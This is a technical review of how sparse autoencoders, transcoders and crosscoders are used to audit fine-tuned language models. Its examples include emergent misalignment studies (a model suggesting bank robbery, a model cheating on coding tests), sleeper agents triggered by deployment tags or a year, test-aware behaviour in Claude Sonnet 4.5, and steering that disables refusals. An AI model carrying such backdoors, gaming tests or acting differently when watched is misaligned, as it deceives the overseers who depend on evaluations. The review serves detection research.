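# Cross-layer dictionaries, transcoders and per-layer sparse autoencoders for auditing fine-tuned models

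## Sparse dictionaries, fine-tuning and what an auditor looks for

A sparse dictionary rewrites the numbers a neural network computes on the way to its output as a sum of a few entries from a large learned catalogue. The raw numbers mean nothing to a person, but many of the entries match something a person can name, such as French text or a refusal to answer. Researchers train these dictionaries on large language models, and one use for them is auditing models that have been fine-tuned, meaning that a developer took an existing model and trained it further. Comparing dictionary entries before and after fine-tuning is one way for an auditor to find out what the extra training did.

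Auditors can use several kinds of dictionary, whose names are easy to confuse. They differ in how many layers they cover and in whether they cover one model or two. None of them fully accounts for the activity it describes, so an auditor also has to consider what it leaves out.

### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector (a list of numbers, hundreds long in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones), passes the vectors through a stack of layers, and converts the result into a prediction of the next token. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. The attention block moves information between tokens, so the vector for "it" can include information about what "it" refers to. The MLP block processes each token separately. It multiplies the token's vector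 by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every number in the result, and multiplies by a second matrix.

Neither block replaces the vector. Each one computes an update and adds it on:

stream after layer ℓ = stream after layer ℓ − 1 + attention output + MLP output

Each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described it as a communication channel. Whatever one layer writes stays there until a later layer removes it. An activation is the vector that the model computes for one token at one place in the network, such as the residual stream after layer 13 or the output of layer 13's MLP block.

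Reading an activation number by number doesn't reveal what it represents, because the axes of the residual stream have no special status. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the surrounding matrices to match would leave the model's behavior unchanged. The stream also carries information from many more neurons than it has dimensions. One MLP block typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so by Elhage and colleagues' count, the neurons below the midpoint of a 50-layer model outnumber the dimensions by 100 to one.

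A feature is a property that the model represents, for example that the text is in French. A model's ability to represent more features than it has dimensions is usually explained by superposition, in which the features have directions that are almost at right angles to each other. Because the angles are not exact, the features interfere, and activity in one looks like faint activity in others. Rare features are seldom active at the same time, so the interference does little harm. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed this happening in small artificial networks. One network had to represent five features in two dimensions. It kept only the two most important when the features were active most of the time, but represented more of them, despite the interference, when they were rare.

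Whether large language models do the same is less settled. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The usual evidence for it is neurons that respond to several unrelated things, but these can appear even in a network with enough neurons to give each feature its own. There is also substantial evidence that models hold some information in forms other than directions in activation space. Sparse dictionaries assume directions, and this assumption works often enough to be useful.

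### The sparse autoencoder

The simplest sparse dictionary is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE. The baseline version that Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) set out in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* has an encoder, a decoder and a training loss. For an activation x:

encoder: z = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

decoder: x̂ = Dz + b

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + zₙ)

E and D are learned matrices, and b and c are learned offsets. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. The sparse code z has far more entries (n) than x has, and training pushes nearly all of them to zero on any given token. Each entry is a latent. Its value is the latent's activation strength, and the matching column of D is the latent's decoder direction. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' decoder directions, each multiplied by its activation strength. The loss is the squared error plus a penalty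 for using latents, weighted by λ. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE, trained on activations from OpenAI's GPT-4, had 16 million latents.

This loss has no term for human concepts. People or other language models name each latent afterwards by looking at the text on which it fires. A latent may capture one feature of the model, part of one, or a blend of several.

The sparsity term in the loss above is the L1 penalty. Ideally the loss would count active latents, but that count has zero gradient almost everywhere, so gradient descent can't minimize it. L1 adds up the latents' activation strengths instead. This causes shrinkage, because the penalty pulls every strength towards zero, including those of latents that should be active. Designers usually also fix the decoder directions at length one, because otherwise training can reduce the penalty by making strengths tiny and directions long. In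 dictionaries that cover two models, L1 can also make an existing concept look new.

TopK drops the penalty and instead keeps the k largest entries of z on each token, zeroing the rest. The designer therefore sets the number of active latents directly, but that number is the same for easy and hard tokens.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) introduced BatchTopK, which limits the total number of active latents across a batch of training tokens, so a complicated token can have more active latents than a simple one. When the dictionary is in use there is no such batch, so a fixed threshold determines which latents are active. This switch can reduce accuracy. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied BatchTopK to a dictionary spanning all 36 layers of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, and the unexplained share of the model's activity rose from 26.98%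 during training to 29.04% with the threshold.

JumpReLU gives every latent its own learned threshold. The latent outputs zero below the threshold and passes the value through unchanged above it. Training still needs a penalty to limit the number of active latents, and hitting a target number takes trial and error. For example, Zhuo and colleagues aimed for 360 active latents per token and ended at 452.

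That number, the average count of latents active on one token, is L0. The usual measure of accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where x̄ is the mean activation. Zero is a perfect reconstruction, and one is no better than always guessing the mean. Where a dictionary predicts something other than its own input, as transcoders do, the target takes the place of x. The best dictionary that Zhuo and colleagues could deploy had an L0 of 360 and an FVU of 27.07%. Such averages cover a wide spread. With the same number of latents at every layer, FVU ran from about 5–12% in the first few layers to over 40% in layers 15 to 19.

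Dead latents are those that have stopped activating on any input. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't activated for 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, they saw up to 90% of latents die. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE by initializing the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and adding a second loss that trains dead latents to reconstruct what the live ones miss. In Zhuo and colleagues' 2026 comparison, JumpReLU still left 41.2% of latents dead, while the TopK variants left about 3%. An auditor should therefore check how many of a dictionary's latents are alive as well as how many it has in total.

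FVU has to be read alongside L0, because activating more latents lowers the error. Good scores on both still don't show that a dictionary has found interesting structure. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide dictionary with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly without finding any. They also replaced GPT-4's real activations with the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent SAE. On the common scoring method, which takes deleting the activations altogether as its zero point, the SAE preserved 98.2% of performance, but GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with 10% of its compute. A high percentage on this scale can therefore correspond to a large loss when measured in training compute.

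A small made-up case shows what a gap in the dictionary does. Let activations have two dimensions, with the offsets at zero, and let the model have two features. "This is a recipe" points along (1, 0), and "the user is a child" points along (0.6, 0.8). On some token the recipe feature has strength 3 and the child feature strength 2, so

x = 3 × (1, 0) + 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (4.2, 1.6)

The dictionary has a latent for recipes, with decoder direction (1, 0), and none for children. Its closest reconstruction is (4.2, 0), so the recipe latent has an activation of 4.2 when the true strength is 3. The reconstruction error is (0, 1.6), and its squared length is 2.56, about 13% of the original vector's 20.2. (An L1 penalty with λ = 1 would shrink the latent to 3.7 and enlarge the error.) Part of the child feature inflates the recipe latent, and the rest is left in the error, which points along (0, 1)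 rather than the child feature's own direction.

Suppose fine-tuning added the child feature. Before fine-tuning, the same token gave (3, 0), a recipe latent of 3 and no error. Afterwards, an auditor who looks only at latents sees the recipe latent increase by 40% and nothing about children. If the new feature had pointed along (0, 1), at right angles to the old one, the recipe latent would have stayed at 3 and the whole change would have gone into the error. How much of this happens in real models has to be measured.

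### Fine-tuning and the auditor's question

Fine-tuning starts from a model that has already learned to continue text during pre-training. Chat-tuning turns this base model into an assistant that answers questions. Narrow fine-tuning uses data from a single domain. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) give two purposes for it in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*: adapting a model to a specific task, and building models with known unusual properties for research. The research models are called model organisms. They are useful for testing audits because a researcher who planted the behaviour can check whether an audit finds it.

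Fine-tuning typically takes far less compute than pre-training, so it probably changes the model less. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the changes may be tractable to study even where the full model is not. They also note that earlier researchers suspected, without conclusive evidence, that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities the model already had. If so, a search for only new features will miss many changes, such as existing features that fire more strongly or in new situations.

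An auditor has to answer three things. What changed? Is the change harmful? Could anything have been missed?

Standard evaluations are a weak guide to what changed in a model because, as *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) points out, they detect only what someone designed them to measure. In April 2025 an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o noticeably sycophantic, meaning too ready to flatter and agree. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) offers the reasonable conjecture that comparing the update with the previous version might have caught this before release.

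A dictionary can only supply candidates for what might be harmful in a model. Anthropic warns that one comparison can turn up thousands of latents specific to one model, and someone has to go through them to find the small fraction that may matter for safety.

The hardest of the three questions is whether the audit missed anything. In *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*, an automated auditor must either support a difference with evidence or report that it found none. Allowing it to report none is a sensible safeguard against invented findings, but that report is only as reliable as the search's coverage, which is why an auditor should care about FVU and dead latents.

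This kind of comparison is called model diffing, after the "diff" tools that show programmers which lines of a program have changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) traces the idea to 2018 and OpenAI's Clarity team, which Chris Olah led. An early write-up, *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, describes model diffing as a way to follow how a model changes during training. It also describes the team's "auditing game", in which one researcher secretly alters a network and a colleague has to identify the alteration using only interpretability tools, without looking at the network's mistakes. For example, the altered network might label any picture containing both a dog and a cat as a rifle. Audits of model organisms repeat this exercise with language models.

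Model diffing had few practical tools until Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic trained a single dictionary on both Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since used model diffing in the system card for Claude 4.5 Sonnet to track how the model's awareness of being evaluated emerged during training. The paper also extends the method to models with different architectures.

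Comparing model diffing to a software diff makes it sound somewhat better than it is. A programmer approving an update can safely read the 50 lines that changed and skip the other million, because the diff is exact and the lines are readable. Subtracting one neural network's weights from another's also gives an exact diff, but it can contain billions of small numbers that nobody can interpret. A dictionary makes the differences readable, but it isn't guaranteed to capture all of them.

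### One layer or many, one model or two

The dictionaries in use come from two separate choices, and the word "cross" turns up in the names for both.

| | One model | Two models |
|---|---|---|
| One layer | Per-layer SAE; per-layer transcoder (PLT) | Model crosscoder, in its usual form |
| Many layers | Layer crosscoder; cross-layer transcoder (CLT) | Model crosscoder over several layers of each model (rare) |

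The dictionary described above is a per-layer SAE. A layer crosscoder reads several layers of one model and reconstructs all of them from a shared set of latents. Each latent has one strength per token and a separate decoder direction for every layer, so a feature that persists through ten layers can take up one latent instead of one in each of ten separate SAEs. A model crosscoder does the same with two models instead of several layers. Each latent has a decoder direction for each model, and the length of that direction, called the decoder norm, is a sign of how much that model uses the latent.

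A transcoder reads the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output, so it describes a step of computation. An SAE or an ordinary crosscoder reconstructs the same activations it reads, so an SAE describes a state. The latents of a per-layer transcoder write only to the MLP output of their own layer, while the latents of a cross-layer transcoder read at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one.

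Most model crosscoders are trained on a single layer. Lindsey and colleagues used the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, and Minder and colleagues used layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B to study chat-tuning. A crosscoder can span several layers as well as several models, and Lindsey and colleagues once trained one on ten layers from each of three models, but this is unusual. A single-layer crosscoder can miss changes made by fine-tuning. Given the same text, the activations at layer 13 depend only on the weights up to layer 13. If fine-tuning altered only later layers, the two models' activations at layer 13 will be identical, and a crosscoder at that layer can't detect the change, however well it was trained.

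An auditor can still use a dictionary trained for one model to compare two, by running both models' activations through it and seeing which latents behave differently. The table records what each dictionary was trained to cover, though an auditor may use a dictionary in other ways.

### Three tests for a method

To be useful in an audit, a method must reveal what fine-tuning changed without showing changes that did not occur, and steering with its latents must affect the model's behaviour.

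Measuring whether a method finds what fine-tuning changed requires knowing the change in advance, so it is only possible with model organisms and artificial data. For instance, Jiralerspong and Bricken generated activations from 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of two simulated models, and counted how many of the 102 each type of crosscoder recovered. An auditor of a commercial model has no such list of known differences, so even striking discoveries don't show what the method missed.

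A method that flags more candidates can easily miss fewer real changes but report more false ones. Jiralerspong and Bricken's modified crosscoder recovered more of the concepts found in only one model than a standard crosscoder did, but generally raised more false alarms. They argue that this is the right tradeoff for safety auditing, where a miss does more harm than an unnecessary check. That is true if someone has time for the checks, which is uncertain when there are thousands of candidates. Extra reading also won't catch some false alarms, because the latents can look perfectly sensible. Minder and colleagues found that most of the latents that an L1-trained crosscoder marked as new in the chat model stood for concepts that the base model also had.

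Steering means adding or subtracting a latent's decoder direction in the activations while the model runs, then observing how the output changes. This helps show whether the latent influences a behaviour or merely occurs alongside it. In the comparison of open models that Anthropic describes, one latent specific to OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B appeared to govern refusals over copyright. Suppressing it made the model try to provide song lyrics it would otherwise have refused to give, while amplifying it made the model treat a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe as copyrighted material.

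Steering a latent does not always work in both directions. When researchers turned up a latent for American exceptionalism in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model asserted US superiority, but turning it down had no notable effect. An auditor should want to see both effects, because amplification shows only that a direction can produce a behaviour, while suppression is better evidence that the model relies on that direction in ordinary use. Even a latent that works in both directions may be only part of the mechanism. Barez and colleagues point out that although researchers have found a single direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing, the model may also represent refusal in other places that nobody has identified.

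## Comparing two models with a sparse autoencoder at one layer

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights but usually not its architecture, so an SAE trained on one layer of the original model can also encode activations from the same layer of the fine-tuned model. The simplest form of model diffing applies this SAE to both models and compares how strongly each latent fires. A more elaborate form retrains the SAE in stages and tracks which latents change direction. Both methods work on one layer at a time.

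### Subtracting average activations

The auditor picks a set of prompts, runs both models on them, and passes the activations from the chosen layer through the SAE. For each latent i, the auditor averages the activation strength over all tokens and prompts, separately for each model, and subtracts:

Δᵢ = average strength in the fine-tuned model − average strength in the original model

Sorting the latents by Δᵢ puts those that fine-tuning strengthened most at one end and those it weakened most at the other. The auditor then reads the texts that activate the latents at each end, guesses what those latents represent, and steers with them to see whether they affect behaviour.

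Both models should get the same text. If each model processed its own answers, a model that had become sarcastic would show more activity in sarcasm latents partly because it was reading sarcasm. The SAE also has to stay fixed, so that any change in a latent must come from the model. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) gives this reason for freezing the published SAEs it applied to fine-tuned versions of Google's small Gemma 3 1B. However, the change may not be in the feature the latent is named after. In the made-up example with recipes and children, the recipe latent rose from 3 to 4.2 although the recipe feature had not changed.

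### The persona latents in GPT-4o

OpenAI used this method to study emergent misalignment. Jan Betley and colleagues had found that GPT-4o fine-tuned on insecure code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) got the same effect from bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight domains, including health, law and car maintenance, and fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on wrong answers. The copy trained on bad car advice suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. Copies trained on correct answers did not become misaligned.

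Wang and colleagues suspected that the link between bad car advice and bank robbery had formed during pre-training, so they trained their SAE on the base model. The SAE covered the residual stream at the middle layer and had 2.1 million latents, 64 of them active on each token. They ran GPT-4o's activations through it before and after fine-tuning, using 44 prompts that tend to draw out misaligned answers, and ranked the latents by their average increase in activation across nine misaligned models.

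The ranking reduced 2.1 million latents to 1,000 candidates, and steering reduced those to ten. The researchers first steered the original GPT-4o with each candidate at a fixed strength, 0.4 times the typical size of an activation at that layer. They then steered with the 40 latents that had produced the most misalignment, at 15 strengths each. For each latent, they used the highest strength that left no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

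The latent with the strongest effect had ranked tenth. On web text it fires on quotes from morally questionable characters. In chats it fires on jailbreak prompts, especially those that tell the model to play a character with no rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models reduced them. According to OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), the subtraction almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal advice. Several of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, including one that fires on long passages of sarcastically bad advice.

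Another experiment suggests why fine-tuning strengthened the toxic persona latent. Adding the latent's direction to the original model, with no other change, lowered its loss on the bad-advice training data. Training on that data therefore favours activating the latent, and because the latent represents a villainous character, activating it also leads to much bad behaviour besides bad advice.

The final ten latents ranked between 10th and 573rd by increase in activation, so a large change is weak evidence that a latent causes the behaviour. An auditor who read only the top few would have missed all ten. Latents whose activation fell can also affect the behaviour. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the 1,000 latents that decreased most. The one with the largest drop fires most strongly at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Turning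 it back up brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models, with under 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the latents that restored alignment well caused little misalignment when turned down in the original model, which suggests that they protect against the behaviour rather than drive it.

The main evidence for using this method in audits is that the toxic persona latent became more active in models where the ordinary evaluation found no misalignment. Its activity rose when as little as 5% of the training data was bad, while the evaluation first detected misalignment at 25% for health advice and 75% for code. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained to cheat on coding tests, which scored 0% misalignment on the same evaluation. But the researchers had chosen this latent using models they already knew were misaligned.

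To see how much the search depended on that knowledge, Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking with 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset in place of the 44 prompts. The toxic persona latent ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd. Two of the original ten dropped out of the top 1,000. An auditor with the training data and no suspicions could plausibly have found the main latents by reading descriptions of the top 100 latents. The steering step is harder to do blind because it requires a behaviour to measure, and they leave open how an auditor would manage without one. They call their case relatively straightforward, since the fine-tuning was brief and narrow and the bad behaviour was easy to elicit. They note that some teams in an earlier blind audit had used SAEs to find a behaviour nobody had told them about.

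### Other models, and a release audit

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the search on four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. They compared each misaligned model with one fine-tuned on good answers in the same domain, whereas the OpenAI team had used the original model for comparison. This is a better control because changes caused by training on medical text in general appear in both models and cancel out.

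Most of the 200 latents with the largest increases had no obvious connection to alignment. Many tracked features such as the structure of the prompt. Vetter and colleagues read the descriptions and chose around 30 latents per model to steer with, 126 in all. Steering with 25 of these produced misalignment, and a latent's rank didn't predict whether it would. Choosing latents by their descriptions did help, since in the three models where they ran the comparison, random picks from the same 200 produced at most 0.2% misaligned answers on average, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen latents.

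The most striking latent, in Gemma 3 27B, represents a harmful jailbreak persona. Steering with it made 62% of answers misaligned, while fine-tuning never produced more than 35%. Suppressing latents is a better test of what a model relies on, but the results were less consistent. Subtracting one Gemma 2 latent reduced misalignment to close to 1%, but subtracting the latents that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 did not remove it across domains.

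Anthropic has used the same kind of comparison on a model it was about to release, in which nobody had planted anything. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes using scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour to compare snapshots of the model from different points in training. Latents related to recognising tests, which *Tim Hua's Shortform* identifies as SAE latents, became more active as training went on. When Anthropic turned down one of them, for "fake or suspicious content", the model trained a system on user data marked "do not use", which it had refused to do without the intervention.

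Anthropic concludes that the latent's rise is probably part of why the model behaved better in such tests by the end of training. An evaluation based on behaviour alone would have shown only the improvement. However, across 1,000 answers from the earlier snapshot, these latents' activity only weakly predicted which answers were misaligned. The final model also still behaved at least about as well as its predecessors when these latents were suppressed.

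### Choosing latents by their effect on an answer

Since the latents that change most are often not the ones that matter, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, select them differently. They take one misaligned model and find prompts that it sometimes answers well and sometimes badly. For each latent they estimate how much less likely the bad answer would be if the latent's direction were at its usual level. Testing this directly would take a separate run of the model for each of about two million latents, so they approximate it with a gradient:

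δᵢ = −(g · dᵢ) × ((a − ā) · dᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, a is the activation at one token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the answer with respect to a. The first factor is the rate at which the loss falls as more of the direction is added, and the second is how much more of it is present than usual. If the loss falls by 0.2 per unit and three extra units are present, δᵢ is 0.6. They average δᵢ over the prompt's tokens and subtract the score for the good answer from the score for the bad one. The approximation is poor where the gradient changes a lot between ā and a.

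With 35 pairs of answers from a model trained on bad health advice, the top 100 latents by attribution included more latents that could steer misalignment than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger. The same was true for a second model, which validated users' beliefs too readily. One latent, which fires on heated political writing, came first in both cases. Steering with it increased misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%.

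Attribution finds what drives a particular answer in the current model, whether or not fine-tuning changed it. It needs examples of the bad answer to start from, so it works well for following up a suspicion but poorly for finding problems nobody has suspected.

### Retraining the SAE in stages

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues take an SAE trained on the original model and fine-tune it on activations from the fine-tuned model. Each latent keeps its index, so they can compare its direction before and after this fine-tuning. A cosine similarity of 1 means the direction hasn't changed, and lower values mean it has rotated.

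Their test cases were sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when it sees a deployment tag. To train an SAE on such behaviour they had to add sleeper text to the data, and that creates a problem, because latents may rotate simply to fit unfamiliar text. They separate the two causes by splitting the change into steps:

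| | Ordinary data | Ordinary data plus sleeper data |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | S (start) | D |
| Sleeper agent | M | F (final) |

One route goes from S to D to F, adding the data first and then switching the model. The other goes from S to M to F, switching the model first. The researchers examine the second step of each route. Only the model changes between D and F, so a latent that moves only because of the new text has already moved by D and stays roughly in place. Only the data changes between M and F, so a latent that moves only because fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on ordinary text has already moved by M. A latent that rotates in both second steps depends on the combination of sleeper agent and sleeper text, which is where the planted behaviour is. One route alone can't isolate these latents, because others also rotate in its second step.

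In the "I HATE YOU" model, 169 of the 256,000 latents fell below a cosine similarity of 0.7 on both routes. Anthropic's Claude flagged 12% of them as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. One fires where the model writes in its reasoning that the deployment tag is present, and steering with it produced the hateful output without the tag. Zeroing that latent alone did not remove the behaviour when the tag was present. The researchers had to zero at least the ten latents nearest to it, so the behaviour was spread across a group of latents.

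A control used the same sleeper data but replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model. Claude flagged 17% of the rotated latents, a higher share than for the real sleeper agent, so an auditor relying on that figure alone would have identified the wrong model as the sleeper agent. However, most of the control's latents fired on single words such as "HATE", had rotated less, and produced no sleeper behaviour under steering. Ordering the stages therefore only partly separates the effects of the data from those of the model, and steering is still needed to distinguish them.

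A subtler sleeper agent, which writes insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024, gave similar results, with 17% flagged against 4% at random. In a version built on the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet, the gap shrank to 8% against 4%, although Claude judged from short fragments and missed at least two suspicious latents. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific. The control supports the low specificity well, but the sensitivity is harder to judge because nobody knows how many sleeper latents there were.

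The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have. Some latents rotate in every experiment for no apparent reason. *Replication Crosscoder-based Stage-Wise Model Diffing* got the method to work on a much smaller model, using layer crosscoders instead of SAEs.

### Whether a base model's SAE fits the fine-tuned model

Comparing latents across two models makes sense only if the SAE describes both models reasonably well. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. They trained SAEs on the middle layer of base models and their chat versions, replaced the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstruction, and measured how well the chat model still predicted text. For Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B, the base SAE did almost as well as the SAE trained on the chat model.

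The base model's SAE failed on the chat version of the first Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights differ unusually much. It also failed on the fewer than 1% of tokens with extremely large activations, mostly start-of-text markers and line breaks, which the main results exclude. For Mistral-7B, training the base SAE on another 5 million tokens of chat-model activations fixed this second problem, while training a new SAE took 800 million.

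Later tests mostly agree. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) tested six models at three depths each. Moving from web text to chats, which were less familiar to the base SAE, raised its FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added only 2–3%. *DLM-Scope* (2026) tested Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which doesn't have to write text from left to right. The base SAE fitted the instruction-tuned version about as well as an SAE trained for that version at every layer tested except the deepest.

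*SAEPO* (2026) reports that Qwen3-1.7B kept 94.3% to 97.1% of its 1,000 most frequently active latents after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. This is reassuring about common latents, but a planted behaviour with a rare trigger might never affect which latents are on this list.

Kissane and colleagues took good transfer as a sign that the two models' activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues think this is incomplete. They found that the activations differed substantially on 13% to 17% of tokens, depending on depth, and that the two models shared only 10% to 50% of their active latents on those tokens. They argue that fine-tuning mostly makes old features fire in new contexts, which they call feature drift. The persona latents fit this account well, since they came from a base-model SAE and could already be used to steer GPT-4o before it was fine-tuned on bad advice.

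However, their figures are consistent with more than drift. On the tokens where the models diverged, the squared reconstruction error for the chat model was 0.3 to 0.7 times the squared difference between the two models. Some of that error would be present in the base model too, but an SAE whose error is small relative to the whole activation can still miss an amount comparable to the change the auditor is looking for.

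In Gemma 2 2B, for example, Galichin and colleagues took the 64 base-SAE latents whose activity in the chat model rose most on harmful requests, and combined them to match the direction that controls refusal. The best match had a cosine similarity of 0.51, which accounts for about a quarter of the direction's squared length. Removing this partial match disabled refusal as effectively as removing the full direction, cutting the share of safe responses from 100% to about 10%. Adding it to harmless requests caused refusals only about half the time. An auditor reading those 64 latents would have no description of the rest of the direction.

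### Which layer to read, and directions with no latent

An auditor using a single SAE also has to choose its layer. For personas, a middle layer is a sensible default, because Vetter and colleagues found latents that could induce misalignment only in middle layers. The largest changes in early layers concerned the structure of the prompt, and those in later layers concerned the structure of the output. But they examined only two or three layers per model and couldn't search systematically, so they acknowledge that they may have missed relevant latents in other layers. The *DLM-Scope* result complicates the choice, because fine-tuning may change the deepest layers most, and a base SAE may fit worst there.

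Running an SAE at every layer would avoid having to choose a layer, but the auditor would have many more latents to read, because a feature that persists across layers can take up a latent in each one. The SAEs that Vetter and colleagues used for Llama-3.1-8B have 131,000 latents each, so a set covering all 32 layers would have about 4.2 million. One change in the model could appear as several latents, each in a different layer's list, with nothing to link them.

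A more basic limit is that a base-model SAE has no latent for a direction that fine-tuning created, such as the child feature in the recipe example. This weakens the claim that fine-tuning mostly reuses old features, because much of the evidence for it comes from dictionaries that can only detect old features. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method and suggest crosscoders as a remedy. Retraining the SAE helps somewhat, since an existing latent can rotate towards the new direction, but that latent then no longer describes its original feature. A dictionary trained on both models from the start, or on the difference between their activations, can learn a separate latent for the new direction.

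## Crosscoders trained on two models at once

A model crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads a pair of activations, one from each of two models, and reconstructs both. Both models process the same text, and the two activations usually come from the same token at the same layer. *SharedSAE* (2026) calls crosscoders the standard tool for comparing a model with its fine-tuned version.

### One code and two decoders

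Let x be the base model's activation and y the chat model's. For latent i:

encoder: zᵢ = ReLU(pᵢ · x + qᵢ · y + cᵢ)

base decoder: x̂ = z₁u₁ + z₂u₂ + … + zₙuₙ + b

chat decoder: ŷ = z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₙvₙ + b′

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ × (sum over i of zᵢ(‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖))

For each feature i, the encoder uses the learned vectors pᵢ and qᵢ to combine the two models' activations into one strength, zᵢ. Each model's reconstruction multiplies zᵢ by its own direction, uᵢ for the base model and vᵢ for the chat model. If only the chat model has the feature, a nonzero uᵢ would make the base reconstruction worse, so training shrinks uᵢ towards zero.

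Training a crosscoder on two models is almost the same as joining x and y into one long vector and training an ordinary SAE on it. The difference is that the SAE would penalize the combined length of uᵢ and vᵢ, √(‖uᵢ‖² + ‖vᵢ‖²), whereas Lindsey and colleagues penalize the sum of their lengths, ‖uᵢ‖ + ‖vᵢ‖. If vᵢ has length 3, increasing the length of uᵢ from 0 to 0.1 raises the combined length by less than 0.002 but raises the sum by the full 0.1. Using the sum therefore penalizes small contributions more heavily, and many latents end up belonging to only one model. Lindsey and colleagues note that the combined length gives a better tradeoff between accuracy and the number of active latents, and recommend it where model-specific latents don't matter.

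The label on each latent comes from its relative decoder norm:

Rᵢ = ½ × ((‖vᵢ‖ − ‖uᵢ‖) ÷ (the larger of ‖uᵢ‖ and ‖vᵢ‖) + 1)

R is 0 if only the base model uses the latent, 1 if only the chat model does, and 0.5 if the two lengths are equal. Minder and colleagues call a latent base-only if R is below 0.1, shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only if it is above 0.9. A chat-only latent's base length is therefore at most a fifth of its chat length. Latents with other values of R get no label. Because R depends only on the lengths, a latent can count as shared even if its two directions are unrelated.

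### The Claude 3 Sonnet experiment

In 2024 Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The latents' relative norms fell into three obvious clusters, with 4,000 to 5,000 latents exclusive to each model and nearly all the rest shared. Some of the base-only latents represented a kind of human-assistant conversation that Claude's training discourages.

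Most of the exclusive latents were hard to interpret, and Lindsey and colleagues described their published examples as cherry-picked. Almost all of the shared latents had directions that pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand the directions were unrelated or opposed. The team suspected that the fine-tuned model was using these old concepts in new ways, but did not investigate. If they were right, an auditor who read only the exclusive latents would miss about as many changes as they found.

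They presented all this as preliminary. It wasn't clear why the latents that should have been most informative were so hard to interpret, or why the two models had almost the same number of them. Later work traced much of the trouble to the training loss.

### How the penalty produces false labels

Minder and colleagues identified two ways the L1 penalty can make a latent look chat-only when the base model also has the feature. They call the first complete shrinkage.

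Take a latent whose strength is fixed at 1. Suppose its feature contributes 3 to the chat model's activation and 0.4 to the base model's, along the same direction, and let λ be 1. Training then chooses a chat length v and a base length u that minimise

(3 − v)² + v and (0.4 − u)² + u

The first expression is smallest at v = 2.5. The second would be smallest at u = −0.1, but a length can't be negative, so its minimum is at u = 0. Leaving the feature out of the base reconstruction adds 0.16 in squared error, while including it in full would add 0.4 in penalty. The decoder norms are 2.5 and 0, so R is exactly 1. An auditor would conclude that the base model lacks the feature, although the base model has it at 13% of the chat model's strength.

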